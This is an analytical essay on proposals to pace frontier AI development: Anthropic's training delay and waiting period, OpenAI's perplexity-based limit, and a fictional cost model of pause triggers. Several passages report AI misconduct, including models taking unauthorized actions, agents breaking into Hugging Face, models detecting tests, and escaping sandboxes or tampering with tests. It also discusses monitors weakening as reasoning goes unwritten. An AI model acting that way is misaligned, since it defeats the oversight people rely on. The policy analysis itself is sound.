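On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first stage, would begin in January instead of November. He said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The essay also proposed principles for legislation.

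OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year had all followed an incident or a worrying test result. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had caused Anthropic's delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had paused for incidents before, stopping work in some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and hardened its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security exit criteria for each reassigned team.

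Anthropic published no such criteria for the November delay, although it could have promised to start pretraining only once it had finished a specified part of its preparations. It has built restricted computing clusters where it now trains and runs its most sensitive models, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). It is also cleaning up its training data, replacing outside software with its own, and moving dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow.

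Delaying before training made sense because weights can't be stolen until they exist, and cleaning the data does little for a model already trained on it. Anthropic's 2023 policy followed the same logic by requiring containment measures before training began. In 2026 Anthropic chose to do something similar, although no rule required it.

### Whether the policy required the delay

Anthropic decided on the delay before it declared, on 10 November, that it had met the automated-research threshold, the obvious candidate for the trigger. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account, points out that the stock-market prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the prospectus at first described the threshold as one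 that Anthropic "may imminently meet".

Even meeting the threshold would not have required a delay, because none of Anthropic's planned responses involves stopping work. Anthropic also probably lacked the evidence about competitors that would have made the promises in Appendix A binding. The pause was therefore discretionary, which the policy allows.

Anthropic made two related decisions at about the same time. It held back the general release of some new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for stronger models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it ran more tests. Of these decisions, the hold on releases comes closest to being required by the written policy, which calls for classifiers at least as robust as those of 2025, but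 Anthropic seems to have applied a higher standard.

Anthropic's written triggers were therefore a poor guide to when it would stop. Its framework did not require a pause when the automated-research threshold was met, and no written trigger called for the pause it did take. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, even a close reader like Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise pace itself unless the whole industry did. By the end of November, Anthropic had announced several steps of its own. Discretion let Anthropic act before it had formally met the threshold, earlier than a rule tied to that threshold would have required. But it also meant that Anthropic could have started pretraining in November as planned without breaking any promise.

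Outsiders also can't easily check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and some people online suspected that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule. The prospectus is the best evidence against this, because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties, as Tech Trenches accepts. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but that is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and some funds had to buy it.

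### How a waiting period works

Amodei's essay also describes a different kind of trigger, in which a developer that finishes training a more capable model must wait for a fixed time before using it to help build the next one. The wait does not depend on evidence that the model is dangerous or on what rivals do. It ends on a set date, which avoids the vagueness of a pause that lasts until the company is satisfied.

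Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks current AI can't do this but may be able to soon, and considers it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow the cycle and give people time to study each model before it influences the next.

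Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it can use it for alignment, cybersecurity and other work aimed directly at safety once it has established that the model is safe enough. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period and will publish any changes.

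Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, for any frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

### A year with four new models

Suppose Larch finishes a more capable model at the start of each quarter in 2027. The table shows the date each model could begin helping to build its successors.

| Larch finishes a model on | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
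|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 15 January | 2 March | 1 April |
| 1 April | 15 April | 31 May | 30 June |
| 1 July | 15 July | 30 August | 29 September |
| 1 October | 15 October | 30 November | 30 December |
| **Days of restricted use** | **56** | **240** | **360** |

With a 14-day wait, Larch can't use its newest model for this research on 56 days of the year, or about 15% of the time. With a 90-day wait, it can't do so for nearly the whole year, because each model becomes available just as Larch finishes the next one.

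Larch can continue its research with the older model. In May, under the 90-day rule, its researchers would use the January model while the April model was in its waiting period, which would keep them about one generation behind. The informal poll of Anthropic's staff gives a rough idea of how much productivity they might lose. According to The Indian Express, staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain with the company's best internal model, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those self-ratings are even roughly right, falling back on an older model would slow research but not stop it.

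Anthropic has recently finished models faster than Larch. It completed three internal models between July and October 2026, according to the same article. If a developer finished one every 45 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers two generations behind, because the first model would become available only when the third was ready.

The wait matters most if AI makes development much faster. If each new model could design and train its successor in a single day, there could be hundreds of generations in a year without a rule. A 14-day wait would limit that to about 26, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four. A developer could still build extra models with older ones, but it could not use a model's new abilities until the wait was over. A 14-day wait therefore slows developers little at today's pace, but it would become a serious limit when people had the least time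 to understand each new model.

### Why Amodei wants a law but not a pause

Amodei first set out his position on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators with access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details needed work.

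The November essay turns this into five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks before each frontier training run or internal deployment, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine frontier models, and the government can block dangerous ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
4. A waiting period limits the use of new models to build their successors.
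5. Developers may not train or deploy models past set capability thresholds until their safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth principle resembles the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks, except that the developer would no longer decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

Amodei wants a law mainly because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. A law would also reduce how much a company loses by waiting. US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, he writes, so a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead. Freedom Bunker cites the size of that loss as an objection to the proposal, but it is a stronger objection to waiting voluntarily, because the order of American developers need not change much if they all have to wait.

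The objection is stronger when the competitor is in China, as Amodei accepts. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, four six-week delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. This is partly why he wants tighter chip controls alongside the safety rules. Cooperation is also harder because China suspects American calls for pacing are a coordinated attempt to hold it back, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

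Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, "we would stop". That promise includes a response but lacks the other parts of a working trigger, because Amodei doesn't identify the evidence that would change his mind or who else could decide that such evidence exists.

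Mowshowitz similarly complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would notice if it couldn't. He also thinks the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a fair request, because the answer would show whether Amodei opposes pausing itself or only thinks it would be hard to get China to agree.

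The article in Observer proposes slowing releases while development continues, much as drug companies keep inventing compounds but test them before sale. This would help against misuse by customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside a company before it released anything.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly in charge of White House AI policy, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Berkowitz reports that in September Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, and wrote that a refusal would expose their proposal as "just another bid for regulatory capture". The six-week delay and the 14-day rule partly meet that challenge, though both are small.

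After the November essay, Sacks made a more specific charge, 凤凰网 reports. Amodei had written that Anthropic supports rules that fall only or mainly on frontier companies. But according to Sacks, sample legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations. Sacks puts today's frontier models at about 10^27, or 100 times as much, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The definition also counted later training, so a start-up that fine-tuned an open model trained with 10^25 operations might have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators.

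If Sacks has described the draft correctly, he is right that the threshold is too low for a law about frontier models. Congress could raise it, and the mistake would not weaken the case for a waiting period. The waiting period would seldom affect start-ups, because they are unlikely to finish a model significantly more capable than the best available. Audits and embedded evaluators are a bigger worry for start-ups, because they would cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

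Anthropic's lobbying has also differed from Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill, reported in October, that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He has not published bill text for the waiting period, so nobody can yet tell whom it would cover.

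### Who would check

Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that anyone could enforce it. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the wording of the law while hiding what mattered. He points out that Anthropic itself already keeps a separate framework for complying with California's law alongside its own policy. He also says that the evaluators now working inside the companies have less access than the promise of "employee-like" access implied, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

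These doubts apply to a waiting period too. Some of the restrictions would be easy to check, since a company could block its capabilities teams from using the new model and give an evaluator records of who used it. The exemption for safety work is harder to check. Suppose Larch's safety team uses the new model during the waiting period to find tasks in the training environment that reward cheating. Removing those tasks makes Larch's next model more honest, but probably also makes it a better programmer. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. For the 14-day trial, however, Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check compliance or to publish a log.

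Giving the job to a regulator is also risky. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could block it. The Commerce Department's unexplained letter in June gives Anthropic reason to take this objection seriously. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than a power to block models, but an agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could turn it into a ban.

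### Which models would have to wait

A waiting period is predictable only if everyone can tell which models it covers, and "significantly more capable" is too vague to settle that. Coverage depends heavily on which earlier model the new one is compared with. Suppose the law covered any gain of 5 points or more on a general test, and Larch's current model scored 100. Larch might then finish three models that scored 104, 108 and 112, in that order. If the law compared each model with the one just before it, none would have to wait. If it compared each with the last model that had been through a wait or was in use when the law took effect, the model that scored 108 would have to wait.

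Developers could also dispute when a model is finished. They save copies of a model throughout training, and a late copy may be nearly as good as the final version. If the wait began only when training officially ended, Larch could use such a copy to work on the next model weeks earlier. A stricter law would cover any copy that passed the capability test, even if training had not ended.

Measuring the gain also takes time. Epoch AI took nine weeks to publish its estimate of how far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, and the estimate had a wide range. A 14-day wait would end long before such an estimate arrived. The simplest solution is to presume that every new frontier model is covered until its developer shows otherwise, but this would delay some models that are barely better than the last. A more precise law would need a measure of capability that rival companies accept and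 can't easily manipulate, such as the one based on prediction error that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed eight days before Amodei's essay.

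## A common limit measured by perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a shared limit and stop there until people can monitor AI systems better. He made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI published together with figures it had previously kept secret. The limit would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other measurements. Developers could pass the first limit once the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone", and further limits would follow.

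This rule combines own-model and external triggers. If Larch and Alder adopted it, Larch would measure its own model and stop when that model reached the limit, whatever Alder had scored. But Larch could not choose the limit, or loosen it alone when its model got close, as developers have often done with the thresholds in their own frameworks. Larch's duty would also be easier to work out than Anthropic's duty under Appendix A, which depends on how advanced and careful Anthropic's competitors are. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing would stop related work at every company after one failed test. Under Pachocki's rule, Alder could continue until its own model reached the limit, so Larch would lose its lead but Alder could not overtake it.

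Pachocki wants a limit soon because he expects AI to start making discoveries about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a stronger model, which began solving them one after another. He thinks similarly rapid advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring probably would not keep pace. The comparison is imperfect because a new training method has to be tested on expensive computers, while a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. Pachocki accepts that his field relies more on experiments, but points out that its researchers have missed simple insights for years.

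### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a test passage is "The train arrived an hour late" and each word is one token. After "The train arrived", the model gives "an" a probability of 25%. It then gives "hour" 50% and "late" 80%.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens that actually came next:

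perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For the three words about the train, the negative logs are 1.386, 0.693 and 0.223. They average 0.768, and exp(0.768) is about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely words. If a better model had given "an" 50% and done equally well on the other two words, its perplexity would be 1.71. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* gives a perplexity of 10 for a model that can only narrow each token down to ten equally likely candidates, and 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty.

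OpenAI reports the average before the last step (0.768 in this example), which researchers call log-perplexity or loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of internal code that it keeps out of their training data. OpenAI did not state the base of its logarithms. If they are natural logs, the usual choice in machine learning, its figures convert as follows.

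| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The last column is 1 divided by the perplexity. Small gains per token multiply over a long text. With the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, the newer model assigns a typical 100-token passage of code about 3.3 million (e^15) times the probability that GPT-4 did.

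### What the measure does well

A developer can calculate perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop a run before the model crosses the limit. Larch can't do this with its virology test, which needs a finished model that answers questions. Perplexity also doesn't depend on elicitation in the same way, because a model that only predicts text has not yet learned to refuse. Even Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

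A perplexity limit also has an advantage over limits on computing power. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said perplexity is a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. For example, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a tenth of Sacks's estimate for a frontier model, and a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss some of these models.

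### Comparing one company's score with another's

Two equally good models can get different scores because their developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Larch's and Alder's models predict a 40-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 8. Larch splits the passage into 10 tokens, so it reports a loss of 0.8 per token. Alder splits it into 8 tokens and reports 1.0. A shared limit of 0.9 would stop Larch and let Alder continue. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives both companies 0.2.

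Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested a correction of this kind, called bits per byte. Microsoft had just become the first company to follow OpenAI's example. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. But Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its internal code to every rival.

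Without such an arrangement, outsiders can compare little, as Anthropic's figures show. On 4 December, Kaplan published a loss curve that runs from the first Claude model to three unreleased ones, the latest of which, from November, shows a steep improvement. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because Anthropic measured loss on its own data in its own units.

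The philosopher Toby Ord worried that even the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens. Without a correction, this would make the later models look worse than they are, as with Alder.

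A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly on the test, whereas normally they are tempted to make their models look good, for example by letting them train on the answers. Larch could leave most computer code out of pretraining, score poorly on a test made of code, and teach the model programming afterwards. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code badly because of what OpenAI trained them on, so the score already depends on the mix of training data. A verifier would therefore need several kinds of test text, and would have to examine what the company did after the official end of pretraining.

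### Gains after pretraining

Perplexity does not measure what a model learns in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed how large this gap is by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
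|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is far more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz noticed the same pattern in OpenAI's graph. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in perplexity, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again only since GPT-5.3.

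Pachocki had listed this weakness himself and proposed using perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan's figures therefore rule out only a limit based on perplexity alone, which nobody at OpenAI had suggested. They do show that a combined limit would have to depend heavily on the other measurements, which Pachocki did not name.

Kaplan's second objection concerns side effects. If companies may not improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend. He also reports that Anthropic's larger pretrained models get lower, and therefore better, scores on an automated test of misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If more pretraining makes models better behaved, a limit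 on it could make them more dangerous at a given level of ability. But the evidence is fairly weak, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because stronger models are also better at recognising when someone is testing them.

### Where to draw the line

Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki concedes that researchers could not have predicted the jumps in mathematics and cybersecurity from perplexity, and says he doesn't know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where on the scale each capability would fall. Mowshowitz questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

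A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, not a measured level of danger. It somewhat resembles Anthropic's old sixfold safety buffer, which the company dropped because it could not tell how large a margin it needed. A somewhat arbitrary number is easier to defend in a shared limit, because the main purpose is to get everyone to stop at the same place.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also objected that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. They are right, since a model that predicts programmers' code well will also predict their mistakes. This matters to customers who want reliable answers, but it matters less for a limit, because a model can be dangerous without being right every time.

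The limits are hard to space evenly because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. It must be above zero, since text always contains some real uncertainty (the train could have been two hours late). If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model at 0.76 is 0.16 above it, and moving to 0.68 closes half of the remaining gap. If the floor is 0.40, the same move closes only 22% of it. Pachocki expects smaller and smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability near the floor, so limits set 0.05 apart could become much too coarse without anyone noticing.

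The choice of number would also favour some companies over others. Microsoft's model, at 0.819, has not yet reached 0.80, but OpenAI passed that level some time ago. A first limit of 0.80 would restrict Microsoft but come too late to restrict OpenAI, unless OpenAI agreed to stop using models it had already built. A limit of 0.70 would leave both companies room to continue and might have no effect for months.

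### The milestone for going further

Pachocki's only example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said chain-of-thought monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. IT之家 reports that Kaplan acknowledges this problem, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to.

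A model with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it out, so a limit on perplexity would stop development roughly where the existing monitors are getting weaker. This gives the limit a sounder basis than forecasts about new abilities do. Kaplan is less worried about specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with a test. He thinks developers can keep tracking these if they strengthen their separate monitoring models as the main models grow.

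"A successor" is too vague to serve as an exit condition. Larch could instead have an outside team plant 100 sabotage attempts in the model's work and require the monitor to catch at least 95 of them without seeing the model's written reasoning, while raising false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest tasks. People could dispute the threshold of 95, but they would be able to tell whether Larch had passed.

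Pachocki also leaves unclear who has to reach the milestone, because he writes of "our" ability to understand and monitor AI. If one company's success lifts the limit for everyone, Alder could pass it without using the new monitor. If each company has to succeed separately, Larch could invent the monitor, keep it secret and leave Alder stuck at the limit. A workable agreement would probably need the inventor to share the monitor and every company to install it, which would be a demanding requirement for competitors.

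Kaplan would rather combine several methods than rely on one threshold. He suggests benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. The last two also appear in Amodei's legal plan. This combination would miss much less than a perplexity limit, but its outcome would be harder to predict, since somebody would have to decide what to do when the benchmarks look alarming and the monitoring tests look fine.

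### Altman and Brockman's two principles

Altman and Brockman turned the proposal into company policy, or at least into a statement of what OpenAI wants, on 30 November. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, contains two principles for shared standards, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises:

1. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these can change as confidence in safety techniques grows.
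2. Before going past each capability threshold, developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards.

The limits could also rise as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman justify the first principle by arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if people could not understand it. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and the most promising basis for thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

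Perplexity suits the second principle better than the first. It measures how well a model predicts a piece of text, so it can't show how much smarter than people the model has become. NDTV Profit reports that Altman called that question "very deep" and one for society to decide.

Neither essay gives a number or a date for the first limit, or says who would verify the scores. A verifier would need access to unreleased base models and to test data that the developers had not seen, and would have to know about every large training run. Altman and Brockman also mention no penalty for a company that crosses the limit, although each company would have an incentive to continue alone, as in any joint pause. They accept that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them. That is realistic, but the need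 for judgement matters much more when nobody has said who would exercise it.

OpenAI's one promise that outsiders can check is to keep publishing its perplexity. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures, and called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers to publish theirs. He doesn't mind if the scores aren't comparable between companies at first, because outsiders can already tell from a company's progress between models whether development is speeding up. He thought securities law might keep Anthropic silent until at least 14 December because of its recent flotation, but Kaplan published ten days before that.

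Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and asked every other frontier developer to promise the same. They did not say what evidence would trigger this promise, and neither did Amodei when he promised that Anthropic "would stop".

### What the industry had already agreed to

In July, Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with more than 1,200 signatories from frontier developers, including Amodei and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not call for a pause, and signing did not commit them or their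 employers to anything.

The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Pachocki's essay attempts to design such a mechanism and gives the signatories a specific proposal to debate.

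The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, contains actual commitments. The signatories were President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking into systems.
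2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord does not limit how capable a model may become, and no finding by an auditor obliges a company to stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two of them could satisfy the accord with different checks. The accord is also not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

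The accord could still matter for the perplexity proposal, because the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could advance that work. The meetings would be a good place to agree on test data and a first limit, if competition law allows it. However, Microsoft, the only company with a score directly comparable to OpenAI's, has not joined. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Chinese developers of open-weight models have not joined either. Trump's remarks at the signing were also hard to reconcile with a shared limit, since he described AI as a contest with "a winner and a loser", IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

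## One capability jump under five trigger designs

This scenario and its numbers are fictional. Alder releases a model with dangerous virology skills in month 0. Larch, which is training a similar model, learns of the danger in month 1. Larch's model has a 60% chance of reaching the same level in month 5. Larch needs four months to build adequate safeguards. Building them costs 1 unit, and each month of pause costs 2 units in lost sales and a weaker competitive position. Larch has promised not to continue with a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, so its costs depend on what makes it start building them and what makes it stop other work.

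### Waiting, preparing and pausing

Larch could act only on its own evaluations, as Anthropic mostly did until February 2026. It would then do nothing until month 5. In 40% of cases its model turns out to be harmless, and the cost is 0. In the other 60% Larch stops for four months while it builds the safeguards, at a cost of 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The expected cost is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

If Larch instead starts building safeguards as soon as it learns about Alder's model, they are ready in month 5, just when it might need them. Larch pays 1 whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous, and it never has to pause. The closest written rule is the duty in the EU code of practice to reassess after an incident involving a similar model.

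Larch could also stop work when it learns about Alder's model, roughly as in Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing. It would pause from month 1 to month 5 while it builds the safeguards, and would be certain to incur a cost of 9. In this scenario the pause does not make Larch any safer, because its model could not have become dangerous before month 5 and the safeguards would have been ready by then anyway. A pause would make more sense if the training itself were dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

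Preparing early costs Larch 1 unit and avoids a loss of 9 if its model becomes dangerous, so preparing is better than waiting whenever the chance of danger is above 1/9, or about 11%. Preparing can still be better when safeguards cost much more. If they cost 10 units and the chance of danger is 60%, preparing would cost 10 and waiting would cost 0.6 × (10 + 8) = 10.8. At that chance, waiting would be better only if safeguards cost more than 12 units.

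### When the rival is only slightly ahead

A five-month lead is generous, since OpenAI's finding about Astra came only four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If Larch's model arrives in month 3, the safeguards Larch began in month 1 need two more months. Larch then has a 60% chance of a two-month pause. The expected cost of preparing early becomes 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, while the expected cost of waiting stays at 5.4.

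| Larch's model arrives in | Pause if it is dangerous | Expected cost of preparing early | Preparing beats waiting if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | None | 1.0 | 11% |
| Month 4 | 1 month | 2.2 | 14% |
| Month 3 | 2 months | 3.4 | 20% |
| Month 2 | 3 months | 4.6 | 33% |
| Month 1 | 4 months | 5.8 | Never |

In the last row, Alder's release gives Larch no head start, so Larch does better to test its own model first and build safeguards only if it needs them. News of a rival's jump therefore helps a company most when it is several months behind the leader, and doesn't help at all when it is level.

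Learning about Alder's model late would have the same effect on Larch as a smaller gap between the two developers. If Larch waited until month 2 for an independent estimate of the model, like Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview, preparing would cost 2.2 instead of 1, even with the original five-month gap.

An early-warning margin on its own tests would also give Larch a head start. Suppose the warning always comes two months before the model becomes dangerous and is never false. Larch would then pause for two months instead of four, at an expected cost of 0.6 × (1 + 4) = 3. That is worse than reacting to Alder when Alder is five months ahead, but better when Alder is three months ahead. Google has a trigger of this kind. The Future of Life Institute records that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for its ability to help with cyberattacks, although it had not reached Google's critical level.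 Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. A company can use both signals and start work when the first one arrives.

### A conditional delay and a shared limit

In a fourth design, suggested by Anthropic's current promises to delay, Larch delays its dangerous model only if Alder has strong safeguards. If there is a 50% chance that Alder has them, Larch's expected cost falls from 5.4 to 2.7. But all of the saving comes from cases where Alder's safeguards are weak and Larch goes ahead without adequate safeguards of its own, which exposes the public to two poorly guarded models. Larch could avoid this by also preparing early, which costs 1 unit, and it would then rarely need the condition.

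A shared limit, like the one Pachocki proposed, could take effect before the scenario begins. If Larch and Alder had agreed on a limit just below the dangerous level, Alder would have stopped during training and released nothing in month 0. If they had set the limit too high, neither company would have stopped, and Larch would need one of the other triggers.

Once Larch reached the limit, it would have to wait for the agreed milestone in monitoring, which could take much longer than four months. But each month would harm Larch less, because Alder could not overtake it. If half the harm from a pause comes from losing ground to Alder, the harm per month falls from 2 to 1, so Larch could stop for eight months under a shared limit with the same total harm as stopping for four months alone. This is the advantage of a joint pause in the prisoner's dilemma.

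### Comparing the five designs

| Trigger design | Speed | Predictability | Ease of verification | Openness to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
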